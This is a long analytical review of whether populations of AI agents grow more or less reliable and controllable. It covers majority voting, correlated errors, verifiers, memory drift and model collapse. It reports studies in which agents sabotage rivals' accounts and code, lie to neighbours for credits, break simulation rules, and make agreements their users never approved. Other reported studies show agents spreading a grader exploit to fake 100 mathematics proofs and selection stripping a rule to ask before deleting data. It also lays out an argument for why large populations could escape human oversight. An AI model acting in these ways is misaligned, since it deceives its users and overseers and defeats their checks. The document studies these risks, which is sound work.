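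The values of p and δ may depend on what is spreading. Agents can try out a method and keep it if it works, which favours useful discoveries over mistakes. A verifier can have the same effect by rejecting faulty work before other agents copy it. But a way of cheating can also work, and it may pass the test that catches honest mistakes. R could then be below 1 for errors and above 1 for cheating, so the population would correct its mistakes while cheating continued to spread.

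## Whether many unreliable agents can form a reliable group

A group can correct its members' errors by giving the same work to several agents and keeping the answer that most of them reach. Engineers have long used this method in satellites, where three computers do the same calculation and two can outvote one that fails. The method works as long as the computers or agents seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same errors too often for it to work.

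### Von Neumann's proof

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. He began with what happens when nothing corrects the failures. A simple memory cell stores one bit by passing it around a loop, and each pass flips the bit with probability ε. After s passes, the chance that the bit is still right is

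½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

If ε is 1%, this falls to 57% after 100 passes. After 1,000 passes, reading the cell is no better than tossing a coin. This is a simple example of the argument from disorder.

The remedy is to run three copies of a machine and connect them to a further part, the majority organ, which outputs whatever at least two of them output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ can also fail, with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is

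η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 1% and each copy is wrong 10% of the time. One vote reduces the error rate to 3.7%, and a second vote, on three such results, reduces it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%, where it stays, so errors still occur at every stage but no longer accumulate.

This works only if ε is below 1/6, or about 17%. Voting then holds the error rate somewhat above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 11%. If ε is above 1/6, the majority organs add errors faster than voting removes them, and the error rate climbs towards 50%.

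The limit of 1/6 applies to the most favourable case, in which every part only compares signals that should be identical. A useful machine also needs parts that combine different signals, and von Neumann could prove the result for such a machine only if its parts fail less than 0.73% of the time. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for each layer of the original machine, so a machine ten layers deep would need about 59,000 times as many. He called it impractical and developed a better design that sends each signal along a bundle of lines. With enough lines, the error rate can be as low as the designer wants. Gács (1986) later emphasised that information decays during a computation unless the machine actively maintains it, which requires massive parallelism.

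The proof refutes the claim that a system made of unreliable parts must fail. Whether it helps a population of agents depends on how well they fit its assumptions. The assumption that votes are counted reliably is easier to satisfy than it was in 1952, because an ordinary computer program can count the agents' votes and will almost never miscount. This makes ε close to zero, so on a yes-or-no question the agents only need to be right more than half the time. The proof also assumes that parts fail independently. Von Neumann made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that dependent failures would be more realistic.

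### Independent errors and shared errors

If three independent agents each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, their majority answer will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Exactly two agents are wrong in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three are wrong in 0.1% (0.1³). With five agents, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose the agents share 2 of those 10 percentage points of error. On 2% of the questions, every agent gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned the same false fact in training. Their other errors are still independent.

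| Number of agents | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

With shared errors, adding agents can't bring the group's error rate below 2%. Readers can't infer this limit from a single agent's error rate, which is 10% in both columns, or from the agents' agreement, since they are also unanimous when they are all wrong.

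Voting can even increase the error rate. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time on a hard kind of question, a majority vote of three independent agents is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

Shared errors make a group less accurate, but they don't necessarily stop it from acting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared a false belief and still coordinated the attack.

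### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success of voting among language models. The models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks. The experiment used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

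Their system splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, an agent receives the puzzle's rules, a strategy for solving it, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes both to the next agent. No agent sees the long history of moves, so earlier text cannot distract it.

Several agents answer each step separately, and the system accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer then wins with probability

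1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose each vote is wrong 0.1% of the time. A system that accepted the first vote at every step would have practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Even if votes were wrong 10% of the time, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance.

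Before counting votes, the system also rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requests a new one. In this experiment, answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

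The computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, s. A longer task needs a larger lead at each step, but the lead grows with the logarithm of s, so the total computation is proportional to s ln s. At an error rate of 0.1%, increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a task about a thousand times longer. This applies only if the task is split into very small pieces. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves and erred on 1% of them, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would need a huge number of attempts before enough of them matched.

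The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error when an answer needed a three-vote lead to win. It called GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model that doesn't reason at length before answering, more than three million times. Most steps needed only three votes, but a few were much harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had run the model twice on 10,000 steps, and it got none of them wrong both times.

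The puzzle is a very favourable case. Every step has one right answer, which follows from a strategy the agents received in advance. The position of 20 disks fits in a short prompt, and a program can check whether two votes match exactly. The steps are also similar enough that the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample and choose k before they began. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have solved the whole puzzle without a language model. They chose the puzzle to test whether agents can carry out a plan, which they distinguish from the ability to make one.

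Most work lacks some of these advantages. An agent trying to find out why a company's sales have fallen doesn't know how many steps the job will take, and ten agents may each suggest a different sensible next step. Meyerson and colleagues say the central question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps. They report promising early results with agents that split the problem themselves, but only for multiplying large numbers.

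They also argue that the method could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit and has less opportunity to collude with others. The argument is plausible for their system, where a central program decides what each agent sees and does, but it doesn't apply to agents that choose their own next steps and write to one another. The method would also help people carry out any long, well-specified procedure, including a harmful one.

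### How many independent opinions a group has

Voting removed nearly all the errors in the puzzle because most of them were random slips. On harder questions, copies of a model often make the same mistake. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to measure how much this reduces the value of a larger group. They named the effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people each pull less hard in a group than alone.

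Their starting point is a formula that statisticians use for samples whose members resemble one another. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With no correlation, 30 agents are worth 30. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 and 30 are worth 1.9, and no number of agents is worth more than two.

The correlation may change as the group grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that ρ = cN^(−β) and estimate c and β from experiments. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same, and a group of any size is worth at most 1/c independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, each extra agent adds something, but less than the one before. If β is 1 or more, the group's value grows in proportion to its size.

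They tested groups of up to 30 agents on three sets of questions: multiple-choice questions in difficult academic subjects (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond), and arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers (GSM-Hard). Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading all the others' answers. Most tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On every set, β was close to 0, so each group had a ceiling.

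| Questions | Ceiling with one model | Ceiling with three model families |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The mixed groups combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers. β stayed close to 0, so mixing raised the ceiling but did not remove it, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe mixing as a way to escape it.

Communication was not the main reason for the low ceilings on the multiple-choice questions, since copies of the model already had a correlation of about 0.97 on MMLU-Hard before they communicated. It mattered more on the word problems, where thirty agents that debated were worth 1.8, compared with about six for thirty that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. It made little difference whether agents read many answers at once or fewer answers over more rounds. For example, agents agreed about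 as much after reading two others' answers in each of six rounds as after reading four in each of three.

Debate still improved accuracy, but apparently because agents considered the question a second time. On the word problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28%, whether agents debated or only reconsidered their own answers. When the researchers showed agents answers to unrelated questions instead, the number of effective agents was almost the same as when agents reconsidered alone. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that groups of communicating agents failed, on average, about as often as a single agent.

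The law fitted well in 44 combinations of model, task and method. It predicted results for groups of up to 30 agents with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family, using values of c and β estimated from groups of up to five. But the main measure counts how varied the agents' answers are, so a group whose members all answer correctly also counts as only one agent. Groups of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that answered 87% of MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, counted as 1.02 agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. This is the correlation that matters for voting, and it produced a ceiling in every case.

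Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and every agent in a group had the same role and answered the same question. The law shows how little adding more copies helps agents catch one another's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much faster a group can work by dividing a large job.

### Larger groups of newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that divided up a large job. Researchers asked each group to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The agents all ran on one of five Claude models and worked for 12 hours.

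Agents proposed changes to the code, and the researchers measured the share that became part of the main version. As groups grew from 10 agents to 80, this share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but both completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The argument from disorder predicts this kind of breakdown, in which a larger group produces more work that nobody can use.

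Newer models did much better, completing most of their proposals even in groups of 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this mainly by having each agent work almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, both shared files and completed most of its proposals. The games were still poor. They ran too fast for people to play and had confusing interfaces, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles to the agents or put one of them in charge.

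Groups did better when the job was easier to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents the task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, without communicating, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The comparison favours the group, because the separate agents had to search only the core parts of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. In the core parts, both methods found about as many flaws per token. The count also depends on the judgment of the agent that made the final decisions. Even so, one agent's mistake didn't disrupt the others' searches, and the group showed no sign of breaking down. Its members built their own tools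 and began to specialise.

The same study found examples of agents making identical choices. When 30 copies of a model started work on the game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents were free to write a story about anything, and several chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a third group, which was asked to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

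When agents all make the same choice, a small mistake can become a failure of the whole group. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system that could handle only a limited number. Each agent tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. But similarity can also make cooperation easier. Agents meant to compete as sellers matched one another's prices to the penny, even when they could communicate only through a public list of prices.

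Groups also often failed to use facts that only one member knew. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on other models managed only 17% to 36%, which is worse than guessing. The agents either didn't mention what they alone knew or didn't press the point once the others agreed. Groups of people make the same mistake. For similar reasons, the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* objects to the idea that agents will become collectively intelligent simply because humanity has.

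Mythos 5 also did best when one of four sources repeatedly lied. Agents had to make decisions, such as which route to take, based on partly overlapping reports, so they could detect the liar by comparing the reports. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

The largest improvement was in how agents dealt with conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage their rivals' work by disabling one another's accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguising their own code as someone else's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most of the 120 runs per model, one agent locked the others out or the agents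 never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force.

A truce did not always give users what they wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers stopped following their users' instructions. These agents had become more reliable as a group by making an agreement their users had not approved.

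The study covers only Anthropic's models in artificial settings, and its measures don't all improve together. It shows that disorder does occur in large groups, but that some kinds have declined quickly from one generation of models to the next. It doesn't show that newer models make more varied choices, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a larger Qwen model had lower ceilings than a smaller one on all three sets of questions. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but still make them together.

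### Whether agents can check one another's work

Agents' ability to check each other's work may also have a theoretical limit. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model cannot reliably carry out or check a task that needs more computation than the model performs. A model that represents each token with d numbers performs roughly N²d operations on an input of N tokens, however hard the question is. On their computer, one small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token input, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

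Some tasks need far more operations than that. Proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative requires checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Sikka and Sikka conclude that an agent given such a task will get it wrong, except by luck, and that a second agent will be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed when Landymore reported on it in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

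The argument is sound for a single pass through a model, but agents make many passes. A model repeats its calculation for each token it writes, so it can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more. Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass still has the same limit and that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks. They are right about the number of tokens when a task's difficulty grows exponentially. The limit on each pass is a less persuasive objection, because a long calculation can consist entirely of easy steps, as when a person multiplies two large numbers on paper.

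Sikka and Sikka cite the failure of reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as evidence for their view. Meyerson and colleagues later solved it with 20 disks by spreading the work over millions of small calls, but no such method would be enough for 64 disks, which require about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, so their result limits individual models much more than populations.

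The proof also depends on a theorem that some problems need more time than others, but the theorem doesn't establish how often an agent will meet the hard ones. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) likewise cautions that the practical implications of a related family of impossibility proofs need careful discussion.

Even when a task is too large for a model, checking the result may be much easier than producing it. Sikka and Sikka give matrix multiplication as an example of a task that is too complex. The standard method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n × n tables of numbers, and they argue that checking the answer would in general take at least as many. But a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds needs only about 3n². It multiplies the tables by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, and it catches a wrong answer at least half the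 time. For n = 1,000, twenty repetitions take about 60 million operations instead of a billion and miss a wrong answer less than one time in a million. Similarly, it is hard to prove that a route is the shortest, but checking that it is shorter than 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up the distances.

An agent also doesn't have to do the checking itself. It can write an ordinary program to multiply the tables, or send a proof to a proof checker, and the limit on the model's own computation doesn't apply to either. Sikka and Sikka also note that developers are working on ways to combine language models with more rigorous methods.

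Such a verifier has another advantage over a second copy of the model, because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the agents in a group give the same wrong answer to 2% of questions and a verifier rejects 95% of those answers, wrong answers get through on only 0.1% of questions. The agents must still find the right answers to the other 1.9%, but the verifier has alerted them to the problem.

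A verifier can reject only the faults it tests for. Carlini's compiler agents had extensive tests and still often broke older features. Many important questions have no such test, including whether a long-term plan is wise or whether a fantasy game is fun. A group can then rely only on its members' opinions, and adding more copies of the same model helps little. This limits how well a population can do such work, but a population with a harmful aim may not need to do it well. A group looking for ways into computer systems, for example, can tell whether an attempt succeeded by whether the login works.

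## Whether a population of agents degrades over time

Computer files don't wear out with use, so a population of agents doesn't age like a machine or an animal. It can still change gradually, which is called drift, because agents write notes, edit their instructions and sometimes retrain on their own output. The argument that accumulating errors would keep agents from becoming uncontrollable depends on drift making them less capable. But drift mainly removes traits that nothing tests, so agents may lose their restraint while staying competent.

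### What can change and what cannot

An agent's abilities come mostly from its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Copying the weights file gives an exact duplicate, so the thousandth copy is as good as the first. Anyone with a copy can check it by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the original's, because changing even one number almost certainly changes the fingerprint.

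*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four things that agents can alter as they work: the model itself, their memory, their tools and how they organise a job. Memory is the easiest to alter because it needs no retraining. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes agents that keep their identity, routines and memories in text files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. A group of such agents can change its behaviour while its model weights stay the same.

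### How long a message can survive copying

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before copying errors destroyed the information in it. Suppose a message has L symbols and each symbol copies correctly with probability q, so the whole message copies correctly with probability qᴸ. Suppose also that an intact message produces σ times as many copies as a damaged one. The intact version lasts only if σqᴸ is greater than 1. When errors are rare, taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

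L < ln σ / (1 − q)

With an error rate of 0.1% per symbol and σ at 10, the limit is about 2,300 symbols (2.303 / 0.001). In the long run, about 30% of the population carries the intact version if the message has 1,000 symbols, and about 4% if it has 2,000. Beyond 2,300 symbols, the intact version disappears. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, but increasing σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it. If the intact version has no advantage, σ is 1 and ln σ is 0, so a message of any length is eventually lost.

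Crossing the threshold destroys the original message, but the population may survive because damaged versions can keep making copies. The threshold therefore gives weaker support to the argument from disorder, which depends on the population falling apart.

The threshold doesn't apply to weights, program code or any other file that a computer copies exactly. It could describe text that agents rewrite in their own words, such as handover notes, summaries of long conversations, or instructions passed from agent to agent. But it would describe such text only roughly, because many changes of wording are harmless and an agent can often repair a garbled sentence from its context. The threshold also doesn't apply if the original note is still on file, because agents can go back to it.

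*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document language models lose when they edit it repeatedly. The study gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was damage. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all models was 50%. In a longer test of four OpenAI models, even the strongest, GPT 5.4, preserved less than 60% of the content after 100 edits, although the losses slowed.

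A few edits caused about 80% of the damage, each reducing the preserved content by at least ten percentage points, while many other edits were nearly perfect. This differs from Eigen's pattern of small, independent errors. Longer documents also lost a larger share of their content, whereas a constant error rate per token would have damaged short and long documents by about the same proportion. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of the content in 1,000-token documents and 60% in 10,000-token documents.

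The test included no selection, because each edit started from the latest version, however damaged. It therefore resembles the case in which σ is 1. Python code was still an exception, and 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, since developers can automatically reward a model for code that works. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o preserved 15% after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, preserved 72%.

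### Models trained on their own output

Weights can drift if developers train each new model on text from the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Ilia Shumailov and others that this can make rare events vanish from a model's output and narrow its behaviour, an effect that became known as model collapse. It happens partly because a limited sample can miss rare things. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a sample that leaves out the disease is unlikely to mention it, and the next model is even less likely to.

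Later research found that the outcome depends on whether new data replace the original data or add to them. Suppose a model only has to learn people's average height, from 100 measurements with a typical spread of 7 centimetres. Its estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 centimetres. If each new model learns only from 100 heights that the previous model made up, the error grows to about 7 centimetres after 100 generations. If each new model learns from all the data so far, including the original measurements, each generation shifts the average by less than the one before, and the error after 100 generations is about 0.9 centimetres, even though only 1% of the data are real by then.

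*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports evidence that accumulating data in this way avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it, where collapse means that errors continue to grow from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) instead compares a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of real data. It proves that the mixture generally produces a worse model unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, because synthetic data can make a model worse without making each generation worse than the last. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, also distinguishes replacing data, which lets errors grow without limit, from accumulating it, which does not.

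By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse in this case as inevitable and lists keeping enough real data among the remedies. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simple statistical model and argues that retaining even 1% real data changes the outcome. Researchers still disagree about how much harm a small share of synthetic data does.

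A population that retrained only on its own messages would come closest to the extreme case. One that never retrains cannot suffer model collapse, although its notes can still deteriorate. Retraining can also damage some abilities more than others. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes language models that stay fluent while becoming less accurate about facts.

### Studies of long-running populations

The most alarming figures on drift come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), in which agents' success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6% and people have to intervene about three times as often. Rath got these figures from 847 simulated workflows, which modelled how agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 might behave, rather than from measurements of running agents. In the limitations section, however, Rath describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. A simulation can show what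 would follow if agents drifted in a certain way, but not whether they do. Rath's suggested causes, such as old material crowding an agent's context and an agent imitating its own earlier output, are plausible but would need to be tested on real systems.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared posts from different days. The daily average soon became almost constant, but individual posts remained very different from one another and new phrases kept replacing old ones, so the site as a whole didn't become repetitive.

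The agents in that study also barely responded to votes or replies, and no lasting leaders emerged. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), by contrast, cites research in which agents moved from their assigned roles towards the kinds of post that attracted votes. If Li and colleagues are right, Moltbook is weak evidence about populations that work together, because its agents hardly influenced one another and had no shared memory of what the community had agreed.

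In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive and could trade credits, write to one another and vote on laws. They could also punch, steal and commit arson, though the rules forbade all three. The towns differed only in the models that ran the agents.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Assaults, thefts and arson | Confirmed false claims to have no credits |
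|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 3 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 237, levelling off | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini town fits the argument from disorder, since its agents failed to coordinate and died without doing much damage. The Gemini town is a counterexample, because all ten of its agents survived even though they told one another elaborate stories with no basis in the simulated world and committed more and more crimes. Agents that followed one kind of rule also didn't always follow others. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they lied most often about being out of credits to get more from their neighbours.

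These results come from one representative run per town, with cheaper models, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had broadly similar results. Most of the differences appeared within the first week, so they probably reflect the models more than slow decay.

The mixed town gives some evidence that agents also change in response to their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in a town of their own. Claude agents, which had committed no crimes in their own town, committed three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The Grok agents improved much more than the Claude agents declined, and three crimes are too few to establish a trend.

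### Whether safety must decay in a closed society

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents cannot keep changing itself, remain isolated and stay safe. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human standards of safety define how likely a safe agent would be to produce any given text.
2. The agents produce a limited sample of text, select from it by their own criteria and retrain only on the result.
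3. No new information about human standards reaches them.
4. Rare but important safe responses go missing from some samples, and training then does nothing to maintain them.
5. So the agents move away from human standards.

The mathematics behind step 3 is the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A photocopy of a photocopy, for instance, can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. If S stands for the safety standard and Aₜ for the agents after round t, the inequality is

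I(S; Aₜ₊₁) ≤ I(S; Aₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about the standard. The sign is "less than or equal to", so the information cannot increase, but it can stay the same. The conclusion that safety must decay therefore rests on the last two steps, and Wang and colleagues assume there that a response fades when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. Their formal result is only that isolated agents "typically" get worse, a weaker claim than the impossibility in the abstract. (They also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, which sets no such deadline for computers with a power supply.)

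The argument would also fail, even for completely isolated agents, if they kept a copy of the original model and used it to judge each new version. They would then never lose the information the original holds about human standards. Wang and colleagues themselves propose periodically comparing agents with the original model and restoring an earlier version if they have drifted too far.

The proof also applies to standards other than safety. If a standard of good programming replaces the safety standard, the same steps show that isolated agents should forget how to program. In practice, programming agents are rarely isolated in this respect, because they run their programs and see which ones work. The results give them new information about programming in every round, but not about whether a person would approve of what the program does.

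Wang and colleagues tested two small systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, agents wrote questions for one another and retrained on the results. In the other, they stored summaries of their conversations without changing their weights. In both, the agents gave in more often to prompts designed to extract harmful answers and became less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the retrained agents went from 3.6 to 4.1, so their answers to these prompts were already harmful at the start. The researchers did not report whether the agents became better or worse at other work, so we can't compare the change in safety with any change in competence.

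Their other evidence consists of examples from Moltbook, such as agents that joined a mock religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. The agents may have been playing along with a joke. Moltbook was also not a closed society. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as any agent, and a researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

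### What selection keeps

Some changes to notes, tools and models are more likely to last and spread than others. For example, agents reuse a note that helped them finish a job and abandon one that didn't. This is selection, as in Eigen's formula, and the agents don't have to intend it.

Suppose agents on a software project pass on a two-line note, and each agent rewrites it for the next. One line is the command that runs the tests, and the other is a rule to ask a person before deleting data. Each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping each line. If the command is dropped, the next agent can't run the tests, so it notices and restores the line from an older note. Nobody restores the rule, because the work goes on as before without it. After 100 rewrites, the command is almost certainly still there, but the rule has only a 37% chance of surviving.

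Selection can remove a rule even if agents copy it perfectly. For example, following a rule to ask a person takes time, so agents without the rule may finish sooner. Suppose other agents therefore copy notes that lack the rule 10% more often in each round than notes that include it. If 1% of notes lack the rule at first, 54% will lack it after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 100.

Experiments have found the conditions for this kind of selection. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store episodes that received good feedback and consult them during similar tasks. For example, an agent that handles complaints might get its best ratings when it grants refunds, and then start granting them to people who aren't entitled to them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when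 the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The paper suggests that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it.

Longer memory can also give agents reasons to behave in new ways. In *SCARCE* (2026), programming agents negotiated over how much working time each would get. The average request grew from one task to the next, and agents formed coalitions and returned favours only if they had enough memory to benefit from doing so later. These agents became more strategic as they ran, the opposite of what the argument from disorder implies.

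Selection can preserve restraint too. If a program blocks every deletion that no person has approved, an agent whose note lacks the rule will fail at its task and have a reason to put the rule back. Competence can also decay where nothing tests it. The agents in the software project might forget why they chose a design, or follow a poor long-term plan for months, because neither mistake makes the current tests fail.

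People who judged the project only by its finished work would not notice the rule about deletions disappearing. They would have to test for restraint separately. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way to do this. The study ran ten societies in which each agent had a fixed character description and a memory that it wrote itself. At set times, the study copied every agent, memory included, and tested the copies outside the society so that the tests couldn't influence the agents still running.

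## Why a population of agents could be hard to oversee

An operator can copy every agent in a population and test the copies only if the operator controls the population and has time to study the results. People who make the argument from scale doubt that anyone will have enough control or enough time. In full, their case runs:

1. A large population does more than people can read.
2. It acts faster than people can respond.
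3. What one agent discovers, the others can use.
4. Operators can replace agents, but the shared memory remains.
5. Tests of single agents don't show how a population will behave.
6. Agents that people try to keep apart find ways to communicate.
7. So people cannot reliably observe, correct or stop a large population.

The obvious way to stop agents from sharing discoveries and memory is to keep them apart, so the argument also depends on the claim that separation fails. None of the premises requires that agents rarely make mistakes.

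### Cheating among 100 mathematics agents

A Google DeepMind experiment is relevant to most of these premises. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published it in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They set out to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

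In one experiment, 100 agents were given 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The statements ranged from easy exercises to unproven conjectures. According to tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, though each had a different mathematical persona. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

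The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately, read a shared library and send complaints to the organisers. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system filed it in the library and closed that problem to everyone else.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found that the grader would accept a false proof. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the grader as a lightweight check that did not fully establish that a submission proved the intended statement. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used this flaw to "solve" the other 34 problems. They learned the trick mainly from the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out why they had passed. The trick also spread through private messages.

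| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

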